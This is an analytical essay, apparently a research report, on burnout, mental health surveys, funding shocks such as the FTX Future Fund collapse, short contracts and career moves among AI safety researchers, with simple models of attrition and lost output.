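The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), defines burnout as exhaustion, mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness, resulting from chronic work stress that has not been managed successfully. WHO lists burnout among the reasons people contact health services but does not class it as a medical condition.

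This definition follows the psychologist Christina Maslach, whose Maslach Burnout Inventory is the standard research questionnaire. Maslach and Leiter (2016) argue in *Understanding the burnout experience* that exhaustion alone is not burnout. They distinguish people who score badly on all three dimensions from those who are only exhausted and those who are only cynical, and find that the cynical group is closer to full burnout than the exhausted one. On this view, a researcher who is worn out after a deadline but still believes in the project is overextended, and may be further from burnout than one who has plenty of energy but no longer cares whether the project succeeds.

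The inventory produces scores, so counting cases requires choosing a cut-off. Older editions of its manual supplied cut-offs that divided early samples of workers into thirds, so about a third of those workers counted as having "high" exhaustion however healthy they were. Maslach and colleagues later called the cut-offs a mistake and removed them.

In *Beliefs about burnout* (2024), Bianchi and Schonfeld conclude that nobody knows how common burnout is. They cite a national study of nearly 7,000 surgeons in training, in which the rate ranged from 3% to 91% depending on the definition. They also cite a review that found 142 definitions in 182 studies of physicians. Estimates for whole populations vary almost as much. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* cites a rate of 4 to 7% among workers, and Maslach and Leiter give 3 to 7% for the Netherlands, which has a formal diagnosis.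 A 2020 Gallup survey put the rate among American workers as high as 76%.

### Burnout and depression

Maslach and Leiter consider burnout and depression linked but distinct, because burnout concerns a particular job while depression affects all of a person's life. Bianchi and Schonfeld reply that a condition can be both job-related and depressive, just as back pain caused by work is still back pain.

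Much of the dispute over whether burnout differs from depression is about questionnaires. One study found the two indistinguishable at high levels, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Maslach and Leiter objected that both of its questionnaires consisted mainly of questions about fatigue, and that earlier research using the same two had found correlations of only 0.51 to 0.54. In studies that used Maslach's inventory, exhaustion correlated with measures of depression at 0.33 to 0.61, and cynicism at 0.28 to 0.47.

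But fatigue is a central symptom of depression, so removing it from the comparison would also be misleading. Bianchi and Schonfeld point to dozens of studies in which exhaustion correlates more strongly with depressive symptoms than with cynicism or ineffectiveness. If so, it is hard to justify defining burnout to include cynicism and ineffectiveness but not depression. A Finnish study that followed people over time found that burnout and depression each predicted later changes in the other, which is compatible with both views.

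The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to leave a job, because a person who is depressed for reasons other than the job may resign and feel no better. Bianchi and Schonfeld also quote a warning that doctors who consider themselves burnt out rather than depressed tend not to seek or receive treatment that could help them.

### What people in the field report

In 2026 a team led by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and related causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were 25 to 45 years old and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Greenberg described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

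The most common complaint was difficulty switching off from work, which 68% reported. Sixty per cent felt like impostors, 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxiety or worry. The median respondent chose six problems from the list. Fifty-two per cent said such problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

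The 59% cannot be compared with the 4 to 7% found in the general workforce using stricter criteria. Greenberg noted that burnout could mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function, and "some experience" of it may include episodes that ended years ago. The figures also cover people working on several causes, so the rate among AI safety researchers could be higher or lower.

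With so few respondents, sampling error alone is 9 to 12 percentage points either way. Self-selection could distort the result more. If, for example, 400 people saw the invitation, 80 replied, and burnout was half as common among the other 320, the true rate would be about 35%. On the other hand, a survey of people who are still working misses anyone who has already left because of burnout.

Surveys of the wider effective altruism movement are more favourable. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2025) argues that the evidence points slightly towards the movement being good or neutral for most people's wellbeing. In the movement's 2022 survey, 37% of respondents said their involvement had improved their mental health, 36% reported no change and 16% said it had got worse. Members who left because of bad experiences are probably under-represented. But for the group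 that got worse to be as large as the group that improved, the number of people missing from it would have to equal about a fifth of all respondents.

These results are compatible with Greenberg's. The 2022 survey asked members, many of whom have ordinary jobs, how their involvement affected them overall, whereas Greenberg's team asked people who work on these problems which difficulties they faced. A researcher can find purpose and friends in the movement and still be unable to stop thinking about work at night. Wise and colleagues add that conditions may have changed since 2022, as concern about existential risk has grown. They know of no comparison between effective altruists and similar people outside the movement.

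Earlier surveys focused on mental illness. According to *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, 45% of 303 respondents to a 2018 survey had been diagnosed with at least one mental illness, while no more than about 25% of the population had a disorder in any of the countries considered. The comparison is inexact because a diagnosis may date from years earlier. It is also impossible to tell whether people with mental illness are more likely to join the EA movement or were more likely to answer the survey. More involved members tended to have slightly better mental health, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The *2021 EA mental health survey results*, based on 352 responses, cannot show how common these problems are, because the organisers designed that survey to learn about the experiences of people who struggle with them.

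Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, surveyed the community about mental health and productivity until March 2026. It promised results for April or May but does not appear to have published them yet.

### The dispute over causes

Many people in AI safety think the subject itself wears them down. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, based on personal observation, attributes burnout to a lack of hope more than to overwork. Someone who expects a project to fail, and expects to die if it does, has little to look forward to. This would explain why some people take weeks or months off and return with the same problem.

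The essay suggests ways to tell whether hopelessness is causing someone's depression or is a symptom of it. If the person feels hopeless about most things, the hopelessness is more likely to be a symptom. If they had long thought AI safety was unlikely to succeed without becoming depressed, something else is probably the cause. These checks might help an individual, but they can't show how often hopelessness causes depression across the field.

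High moral stakes could have a similar effect even on people who remain hopeful. In the interview with Greenberg, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours said therapists who treat people working on existential risk had noticed that early excitement often gives way to a constant, low-level sense of emergency, in which people check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. One survey respondent felt the need was so great that "no amount of work registers as enough". This can be worse when colleagues are also friends and housemates, because evening conversations return to the same subject.

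The other explanation is that AI safety has the ordinary problems of competitive research. People work long hours, compare themselves with impressive colleagues and worry about their next position. The field may underrate this explanation because it is less flattering than the idea that people suffer from the importance of their work.

Early-career academics, most of whom do not work on threats to humanity, report many of the same difficulties. The table's figures for them come from the journal *Nature*'s surveys of 6,320 PhD students and 7,600 postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD), smaller studies of PhD students in Australia and Berlin, and a meta-analysis of PhD students' mental health.

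| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work and private life | 68% have trouble switching off | 78% of PhD students rank work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students have them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% report anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29% report hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms |
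| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of Berlin PhD students were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% have considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdocs have considered leaving over mental health |

The questions differ too much to show which group is worse off. A respondent who ticks "anxiety or worry" on a list may be far below the threshold for clinical symptoms, so the academics could well have the more serious problems. The table does show that a group can have high rates of distress without believing that a catastrophe is approaching.

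Defenders of the first explanation reply that academia is a poor comparison, because low pay and a shortage of permanent posts have made academics' mental health notoriously bad. AI safety has more money, so if its workers are just as distressed, something else must be affecting them, and the subject matter is an obvious candidate.

This reply depends on the assumption that a well-funded field offers secure jobs, but many AI safety researchers live on fellowships and grants that last only months. Their distress could come from the same insecurity that postdocs face. A better test would compare researchers in permanent posts with researchers on short grants who hold similar views about the risk from AI. If the two groups were equally burnt out, insecurity would be an unlikely cause. Comparing people who have similar jobs but different expectations of catastrophe would test the effect of belief.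 No published survey appears to include either comparison.

Research on other occupations suggests that workload explains less burnout than people tend to assume. Bianchi and Schonfeld describe a meta-analysis of 48 studies that together followed 26,319 people over time. Job stressors such as heavy workloads and time pressure had only small effects on later burnout. There was stronger evidence that burnout increases later job stressors, perhaps because people who are burnt out fall behind and then face more pressure. Another meta-analysis, of 29 studies, reached similar conclusions. Bianchi, Swingler and Schonfeld (2024), in *Burnout*, describe the link from job stress to burnout as tenuous.

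These findings support the claim that overwork is rarely the only cause of burnout, but they don't show that hopelessness explains the rest. Personality, physical illness and trouble at home are also plausible causes. Small average effects across many occupations also don't rule out a large effect in one unusual field. Maslach and Leiter list six areas in which a job can fit a person badly: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. A researcher who thinks AI companies will ignore safety research lacks control, and one who spends half the year on grant applications may lack both control and reward. Both explanations of burnout in AI safety therefore fit the standard theory.

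The cause of burnout also affects whether leaving the field would help. A researcher who takes a permanent job in another industry no longer has to worry about the next grant, but one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe will probably still expect it after resigning. Burnout therefore gives people a strong reason to leave if their main problem is insecurity. Some whose main problem is dread may stay because they would feel no better elsewhere, and the loss would then mostly be reduced output.

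### From burnout to departure

The 45% figure for people who had considered cutting back or leaving does not predict how many will leave. If everyone who leaves comes from this group, 10% of the group would have to leave each year to produce an attrition rate of 4.5% for the whole field, and a third would have to leave each year to produce a rate of 15%. The question also grouped cutting back with leaving, but someone who goes from 60 hours a week to 40 has cut back and is still a full-time researcher.

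In other occupations, people who are burned out are more likely to intend to leave their jobs and to actually leave, though turnover figures also count people who change employers but stay in the occupation. Maslach and Leiter report that cynicism is the dimension of burnout that best predicts turnover. This suggests that surveys of people in AI safety should ask whether they still believe in their work, as well as whether they are tired. *The Elephant in the Room* links burnout among doctors to part-time work and early retirement.

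Maslach and Leiter also acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested directly whether burnout causes these outcomes, because most studies survey people only once. Bad management, for example, could cause both burnout and resignations. In that case, treating the burnout without replacing the manager might prevent few departures.

How much attrition burnout could explain depends on how common it is and how much it raises the chance of leaving. If *p* is the share of people who are burnt out and they leave at *k* times the rate of everyone else, then the share of departures that would not occur without burnout is:

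p(k − 1) / (1 + p(k − 1))

Suppose burnt-out researchers are twice as likely to leave as others (k = 2), and burnout causes the whole difference. If 59% of the field is burnt out, burnout accounts for 37% of departures, and preventing it would reduce an attrition rate of 15% to about 9.4%. If only 5% meet a stricter definition, it accounts for less than 5% of departures. People with severe burnout are presumably more likely to leave than people with mild burnout, but even if they left at five times the normal rate, severe burnout would account for only about 17% of departures.

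No study appears to have measured *k* in AI safety. An organisation could estimate it by giving staff a short burnout questionnaire each year and recording who had left the field two years later. Because departures are few, several organisations would need to combine their data.

### Lower output among people who stay

Maslach and Leiter report that people who stay in their jobs while burnt out are less productive and do worse work. Burnt-out workers can also cause conflict with colleagues and disrupt shared tasks. In AI safety, a burnt-out mentor could affect more people, since a few experienced researchers supervise many of the newcomers.

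Some burnout comes in cycles. One respondent to Greenberg's survey alternated between frantic work and periods of deep burnout and procrastination. Greenberg regards this as a bad strategy even for someone who cares only about results, and compares it to an athlete training at full intensity every day. Someone who works 55 hours a week for six months and then manages only 10 hours a week for three months averages 40 hours a week, the same as an ordinary working week.

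In a rough calculation in 2026, Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 estimated that mental health problems reduce AI safety's total output by 6 to 7%, with an 80% interval of about 3 to 13%. Nobody appears to have checked the calculation in detail. If the estimate is right, a field of 1,100 people loses the equivalent of about 70 full-time workers, with a range of 33 to 143. If the whole loss fell on the 52% who reported at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, each of them would be losing about 12% of their output.

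The 2018 survey of effective altruists provides a partial check. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* reports that the 303 respondents had worked 16,737 hours in the previous two weeks and missed 1,758 because of mental health problems. They lost 9.5% of the hours they would otherwise have worked. This excludes any fall in productivity while they were working, but the sample probably overrepresented people with mental illness. If people with a diagnosis accounted for all the missed hours, and they made up 25% of the movement rather than 45% as in the sample, the loss would be 5.3%.

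That is close to the model's estimate, but it covers mental illness, which is a broader category than burnout, and many of these respondents would have lost time in any job. Some of the stress may also be hard to separate from motivation. People change careers and work hard on AI safety because they believe the stakes are enormous, and the same belief makes it hard to relax. Better support could therefore recover only part of the lost time.

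Even a modest loss of output can matter as much as a large change in attrition. Removing a 6.5% loss would raise the field's output by 7%. Over ten years, ignoring training, a recruit's expected work would also rise by 7% if annual attrition fell from 5% to about 3.5%, or from 15% to 13.3%.

Burnout can lower people's output or lead them to leave the field, and which causes the larger loss depends on how often episodes end in departure. Suppose each episode means a year at half pace, which loses half a year of work. If someone with ten years to go leaves when attrition is 15% a year, the field loses 5.2 expected years of work. Departures then cause the larger loss only if more than about one episode in ten ends in one. At 5% attrition, people who leave would otherwise have stayed longer, so the threshold is about one in 16.

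### What reduces burnout

The evidence on treating burnout is much weaker than the amount of advice suggests. Maslach and Leiter found very little research that had evaluated ways to reduce burnout, and hardly any of it resembled a randomised trial. Most studies followed a single group of volunteers and stopped when the treatment ended. Eight years later, Bianchi and Schonfeld still described the results of burnout-specific treatments as not fully conclusive.

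Employers usually respond to burnout by trying to change the individual, through relaxation, time management or therapy, although Maslach and Leiter think that working conditions matter more. One of their better examples is a programme to improve civility among healthcare colleagues. Cynicism declined as civility improved, and the change was still present a year later. That makes management and working relationships reasonable targets for AI safety organisations, especially as cynicism is the dimension of burnout most closely linked to turnover. The result does not show that similar training would work among researchers whose main trouble is fear of AI.

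Swedish researchers compared cognitive group therapy with focused psychodynamic group therapy for people on long-term sick leave with work-related depression. Maslach and Leiter report that both helped people return to work and that neither was more effective. If all competent therapies work about equally well, AI safety organisations could do more good by paying for prompt access to therapists than by searching for the ideal method.

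Therapy may still need adapting. Greenberg explains that therapists using cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, often ask anxious patients to examine the evidence for their fears. That is unlikely to reassure someone who has studied the risks from AI for years and concluded that they are serious. Greenberg recommends working on habits instead, for example by relying on a few trusted sources of AI news. Greenberg thinks constant checking keeps anxiety going, just as a nervous flyer who studies every weather forecast never learns that flying is safe. The advice is plausible, but Greenberg's survey did not test it.

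Rethink Wellbeing offers the most relevant programme, an eight-week online CBT course for people who work on effective altruist causes or hope to. Groups of five or six meet weekly with a trained volunteer, under the supervision of a clinical psychologist. Participants in the previous year reported 20 to 30% fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also reported being more productive, by the equivalent of about eight extra working hours a week, six of them on work they considered impactful. Thirty per cent said they had become more committed to their work in effective altruism.

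These gains probably overstate the course's effect. Eight hours a week is almost three times what the average respondent to the 2018 survey was losing to mental health problems, although people who join such a course presumably have more to regain. They also tend to apply when they feel unusually bad, and many would have improved without help. Rethink Wellbeing reports similar results in three successive years, but the same bias would affect each year, and its summary includes no comparison group.

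The course takes about five hours a week, or 40 hours in total. A real gain of eight hours a week would make up for that time in five weeks, and a gain of one hour would take 40 weeks. A trial could offer places at random to half of the applicants and ask the others to wait. If the change in people's weekly productive hours has a standard deviation of 12, a trial with about 35 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-hour gain. For the same chance of detecting a two-hour gain, it would need about 560 people in each group.

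## Funding shocks and short contracts

Steady attrition removes a few people from a field each year, and newcomers can gradually replace them. A funding shock can force out hundreds within months, including experienced researchers who would have trained their replacements.

### What a shock adds to the attrition rate

Suppose AI safety loses people at a rate of 5% a year, and each year also has a one-in-ten chance of an event that drives out 30% of those who remain. A 30% loss reduces headcount as much as 0.357 (−ln 0.7) of accumulated attrition. The average rate is therefore:

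h = 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.357 = 0.086

Over many decades, a group of researchers would shrink by about 8.6% a year. The rate for calculating one recruit's expected working years is slightly lower, about 8%, because the recruit has a 3% chance each year of leaving in a shock. With no training time, the recruit would do 6.9 years of work over ten years, compared with 7.9 without shocks.

What happens to any particular group depends mostly on how many shocks it meets:

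| Shocks in ten years | Probability | Still in the field after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 61% |
| One | 39% | 42% |
| Two | 19% | 30% |
| Three or more | 7% | 21% or less |

Short studies measure this kind of risk badly. Most follow-ups of fellowship alumni cover about two years, and in this example 81% of two-year periods contain no shock. Researchers would measure attrition of 5% a year in those periods, but 23% in a period with one shock.

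How quickly a field recovers from a funding shock depends on how many of its mentors leave. Suppose a field of 1,000 people has 100 mentors who each train two newcomers a year, and a shock removes 300 people. If none of the 300 are mentors, the field gets back to 1,000 in 1.9 years. If 30 are mentors, it takes 3.1 years, and if 50 are, it takes 5.2 years. These figures assume that funding returns at once and nobody new becomes a mentor in the meantime.

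However, researchers who lose a grant don't always leave the field. If 30% of the field lost their funding but two thirds of them found other safety work, the shock would remove only 10% of the field, and the average attrition rate would be 6.1%. The most useful fact about past shocks is therefore where the people who lost funding went.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Bankman-Fried's foundation, launched in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*), and by September it had awarded $160 million (Fortune, 2022). About $30 million of this was earmarked for AI safety. On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff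 resigned and told grantees that it was unlikely to honour its commitments.

Howcroft described one grantee, a PhD student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, who had won $158,000 but had not yet received it. The student's college set a deadline of 31 January 2023 for finding other money. The student found none and left the next day, after asking to put the place on hold for the rest of the academic year. The loss was about eight months of work if the student came back that autumn, and possibly a whole career otherwise.

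Grantees who had already received their money risked losing it, because US bankruptcy law can require people to return payments made in the 90 days before a filing. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had been in touch. None the lawyer had spoken to had received a formal demand for repayment, but they couldn't be sure the money was safe to spend. One grantee believed hundreds of university students had received smaller sums of $10,000 to $50,000.

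Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and the main funder of AI safety outside the AI companies, quickly offered help. Its call for applications, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, was open both to people who had never received their money and to those who wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, in addition to its grants to affected organisations. That would cover about 30 people at $25,000 each, but Open Philanthropy did not report how many people received money or what they did next. A "career transition" could be a move to another safety job or out of the field.

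No published study appears to have followed up the people behind the 262 grants. A researcher could still trace many of them through archived copies of the fund's website. Comparing grantees who had received all their money by November 2022 with those still waiting would give a rough estimate of how much losing a grant raises the chance of leaving the field.

### The tighter grants of 2023

The collapse also affected people who had never applied to FTX, because its former grantees competed with them for the remaining money. Open Philanthropy warned in November 2022 that it would have to fund a smaller percentage of the projects it considered. It paused most new "longtermist" grants, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community.

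Two months later, Open Philanthropy had set a new standard for longtermist grants. Its staff had ranked nearly all of those made in the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, estimated that about 55% of the money would have qualified under the new rules. Still, he expected total spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked other funding. A funder can thus keep its budget constant while many of the people it supports lose their grants. Karnofsky expected to discontinue more grants than usual but said that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan.

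Small grants to individuals were under more immediate pressure. In August 2023, Linch and calebp appealed in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports many independent AI safety researchers. They thought the fund could make good use of $1 million a month, but expected only about $2.1 million over the next six months. One of the fund's managers wrote that many MATS participants had applied for money to continue their research and that good applications were waiting because the fund couldn't pay for them.

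Two weeks later, the appeal had raised $3.3 million, including matching money from Open Philanthropy. This was enough to spend about $550,000 a month. The worst of the shortage was therefore brief, but a short delay can matter a lot to someone whose stipend has just ended and who has an offer from a software company. The number of applicants who took such offers is unknown.

A donor suggested that the fund could stretch its money by paying half of each grant upfront and the rest a few months later, when larger donations were likely to arrive. The donor would rather support 14 researchers this way than 10 paid in full upfront. A fund manager replied that living on a 12-month grant was already hard. With three-month grants, the manager expected to lose some people to universities and companies, and expected many of the others to spend much of their time looking for jobs.

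### A university institute and a government agency

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute helped to establish AI safety as an academic subject. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its researchers, attributes its closure mainly to a conflict with the university's philosophy faculty, which stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds from 2020. Sandberg acknowledges that the account is not unbiased. The institute did not close for lack of money, as it never spent a large part of the £13.3 million it received from Open Philanthropy in 2018.

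The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff at its peak. During the freeze it lost senior researchers and most of a promising group of junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. The field seems to have lost far fewer people than FHI did. FHI's largest team had already left in 2021 to become GovAI, which now runs one of the fellowships that Clay studied. FHI's closing statement said that its alumni would continue the same research at Oxford and elsewhere, but neither the statement nor Sandberg gives a count of how many did.

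The freeze may have harmed the field more by preventing recruitment than by causing departures. From 2018 the institute had offered promising young researchers two-year posts, which are long for AI safety training, and it presumably couldn't fill them during the freeze.

In the United States, the first cuts of 2025 were much smaller than people had feared. In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all probationary staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, expected to lose their jobs and that the cuts would gut the institute. Two weeks later, Axios (2025) confirmed that NIST had dismissed 73 people. Of these, 42 worked in offices that supported the semiconductor industry, and none were technical staff.

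The threat of cuts can drive people out even if their own jobs survive. The American Institute of Physics reported that National Science Foundation employees were leaving for other jobs because of layoffs and the threat of more. About a dozen senior cybersecurity officials were leaving NIST, according to unnamed sources in a report that Fierce Sensors summarised. They included the head of its computer security division. Neither case shows how many people left the AI Safety Institute, but both suggest that experienced people, who have the best alternatives, may be the first to leave during a shock.

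### Dependence on a few funders

In 2022 Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the money for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and 84% for its sister fund, which supports the effective altruism community. An AI safety researcher could therefore apply to several funders and still depend largely on the same donors.

Having more funders helps if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each funder independently has a 5% chance of stopping in any year. A field that gets 60% of its money from one funder has a 5% chance each year of losing that 60%. If six funders each provide 10% instead, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing 30% or more of the field's money in one year is only about 0.2%.

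In 2022, the year FTX collapsed, several sources of money shrank together. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value that year. This was partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell. Linch and calebp also thought that falling technology shares and cryptocurrency prices had reduced donations from individuals. Open Philanthropy still increased its grants across all causes from about $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, so a funder with large reserves can keep spending after its assets fall.

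Donors can also change their priorities. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later withdrew from a few areas that together received less than 5% of its annual grants. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise.

The prospects for new funding improved greatly in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and it is unclear which causes they will choose. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope to receive some of this money.

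Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledges and that the amounts depend on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic also matches employee donations at up to three to one, so if an employee changes their mind, a charity could lose up to four times the employee's own gift.

If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide $112 million a year, enough to employ 560 people at $200,000 each. The field would grow from 1,100 people to 1,660. If the share price then halved, 280 of the new posts, or 17% of the field, would lose their funding. Donors could reduce this risk by selling shares early and keeping several years' worth of grant money in other investments. However, the shares would probably be worth most if AI advanced quickly, when safety research might be most urgent, which is a reason to keep them.

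### Moving between temporary posts

Even without a shock, many people in AI safety have to look for new funding every few months. People who run training programmes projected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, and about 300 in other kinds of work. Since most fellowships last two to five months, the research places would provide about 330 to 1,040 person-years of labour, or less if many are part-time. For comparison, McAleese estimated the whole field at 1,100 FTEs in 2025.

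Longer-term posts are much scarcer. If a field of 1,100 people grows by 20% a year and replaces another 10%, it has about 330 openings a year. About 2,000 people might hold the 2026 research places, allowing for those who do two fellowships, so there would be one opening for every six of them. If the field has 3,000 people, there would be 900 openings, nearly one for every two. Fellows also compete with applicants from outside, and employers who spoke to MATS in late 2025 mostly wanted senior people who needed little supervision.

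Applying takes a lot of time. An experienced applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet some posts stay empty for months because employers would rather have a vacancy than risk hiring the wrong person.

Some people in AI safety conclude that the field's high retention partly reflects people moving between temporary positions. This is plausible, since about a fifth of the fellows in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship and few of the MATS extension fellows had found jobs at established organisations. It isn't clear how much of the retention these moves explain. 80,000 Hours has been collecting career data from people in the field since 2024 but does not appear to have published how many of them have secure jobs.

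Short contracts also create more occasions on which people can leave. If *q* is the chance of finding another post when a contract ends, and contracts last *L* years, then the attrition rate is:

h = −ln(q)/L

| Length of contract | Leave each year if 90% find another post | Leave each year if 95% do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 27% | 14% |
| 1 year | 10% | 5% |
| 2 years | 5% | 3% |
| 3 years | 3% | 2% |

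More than 98% of people on four-month contracts would have to find another post each time a contract ended for only 5% to leave the field each year. The formula overstates the losses if people who find nothing at first keep trying, or if each post makes the next one easier to get. Apart from causing stress, short contracts also take working time from people who stay in the field, which the formula leaves out. Someone who spends 80 hours looking for each new post loses 15% of the working time in a four-month contract, but only 2.5% in a two-year one.

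The case for short contracts is that they let people find out cheaply whether the work suits them. Linch and calebp describe this as one of the purposes of the LTFF's small grants. Suppose that 40 out of 100 newcomers are unsuited to research. Funders would pay those 40 for 80 person-years if everyone started on a two-year contract, but for only 10 if everyone started with a three-month trial. The savings would pay for another two years of work from 35 of the people who are suited to it. The 40 who are unsuited also benefit, because they can return to their old careers after three months away.

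The fellow and the funders learn most about whether the work is a good fit from the first fellowship. By a third, they should already know a good deal, and another three months adds little. It therefore makes sense to keep first fellowships short and make the next contract much longer, if there is money for it.

### Longer grants and bridge funding

Longer contracts already exist in a few places. MATS funds many of its fellows for another 6 to 12 months, and FHI's programme for young researchers lasted two years. Longer contracts are harder to offer when money is tight. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would hesitate to make even implicit long-term commitments to projects that only just met its new standard, because it might have to raise that standard again.

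Bridge funding supports people for a few months while they look for a new grant or job. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy offered it, and Nonlinear, a smaller organisation, set up an emergency fund for people who had been counting on Future Fund grants. No published evaluation appears to show whether either scheme kept people in the field.

Open Philanthropy tried to make the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) less dependent on it by replacing its fixed grants with a match of two dollars for every dollar others gave, up to $3.5 million. Open Philanthropy therefore provided two thirds of the combined donations and matching money, compared with 40% of the fund's money in 2022. The scheme could make the fund more independent only if the new donors kept giving after the match ended.

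The value of bridge funding depends on how many recipients would otherwise leave. If six months of support costs $50,000 and a third of recipients would have left for good without it, each person kept costs $150,000. That is a lot to pay for a newcomer if the field can train another for $30,000, the figure assumed in the discussion of AI Safety Camp, but it may be cheap for a mentor. In the earlier example of a field of 1,000, keeping the 30 mentors who would have left would cost $4.5 million at this rate and shorten the recovery by more than a year. Funders would need to set that money aside beforehand, in assets unlikely to fall at the same time as everyone else's.

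## Moves into AI companies, into capabilities work and out again

Researchers whose grants run out can often find work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Others leave secure nonprofit jobs to join these companies. Attrition rates describe these moves badly because they show only whether someone stayed in the field. Joining a company's safety team counts as staying and joining a capabilities team counts as leaving, but people in AI safety disagree about how much good the first move does and how much harm the second does.

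### Four moves and what they are worth

A researcher can move from a nonprofit or university to a company's safety team, from safety research to capabilities work, from safety work to founding an AI company, or from a company to safety work outside it. Suppose, as before, that a year of safety research at a nonprofit is worth +1. The table gives made-up values for the alternatives. The supporter believes that company safety teams do unusually useful work, and the critic believes that they mostly help the companies move faster.

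| Destination | Has the person left the field? | Yearly value, supporter | Yearly value, critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the nonprofit | No | +1 | +1 |
| Company safety team | No | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Capabilities work | Yes | −0.1 | −1 |
| Founds an AI company | Depends on the company | +10 | −10 |
| Unrelated job | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that 15 of 100 nonprofit researchers leave in a year. Eight join company safety teams, three go into capabilities work, three take unrelated jobs and one founds an AI company. The nonprofits lose 15% of their staff, but the field loses only 6% or 7% of its people, depending on whether the founder counts as having left. The group's yearly output rises from 100 to 106.7 using the supporter's values and falls to 70.4 using the critic's. The founder accounts for 20 of the 36 points between the two results.

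A safety researcher's move from a company back to a nonprofit reverses the first move. The supporter counts it as a loss of 0.5 a year, and the critic counts it as a gain of 1.2. The attrition rate is zero in both cases.

### Pay, tenure and numbers

There appears to be no public count of people trained in AI safety who now do capabilities work. In the closest figures, which cover fellowship alumni, between about 4% and 10% work in capabilities jobs or outside the safety teams at leading companies.

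Pay is an obvious attraction. According to Fortune (2024), experienced AI researchers and engineers had reportedly received packages worth as much as $10 million. That is the top of the market, and a poor guide to what a typical safety researcher would be offered. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) notes that government bodies working on AI risk can't match company pay and find it harder to recruit as a result.

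People who leave safety work for highly paid jobs can also compensate by donating. If a year of capabilities work again counts as −0.5 researcher-years of safety work, moving into it from safety work is a net loss of 1.5 researcher-years annually. At $200,000 per researcher, a donation of $300,000 a year would fund that much extra safety work, and some company staff could afford this. But the donation replaces an experienced person with newcomers, who need mentors, and mentors are scarce.

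There is little evidence about how long people stay at the companies. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026 after three and a half years and claimed to be "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This could reflect very high turnover or just fast hiring. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody ever leaves, only 9% of employees will have been there for more than three and a half years. If it still doubles but loses 20% of its staff each year, the share is about 4%, so Robinson would be among the longest-serving staff in both cases.

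### Where people went

The best-known departures include clear examples of every move except the one from safety research to capabilities work.

| Who left | When | Destination | Type of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven OpenAI staff | 2021 | Founded Anthropic | Founding an AI company |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Anthropic | Between company safety teams |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence | Founding an AI company |
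| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project | Company to outside safety work |
| John Schulman, OpenAI | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines | Between companies, then unclear |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Nonprofit policy work | Company to outside safety work |
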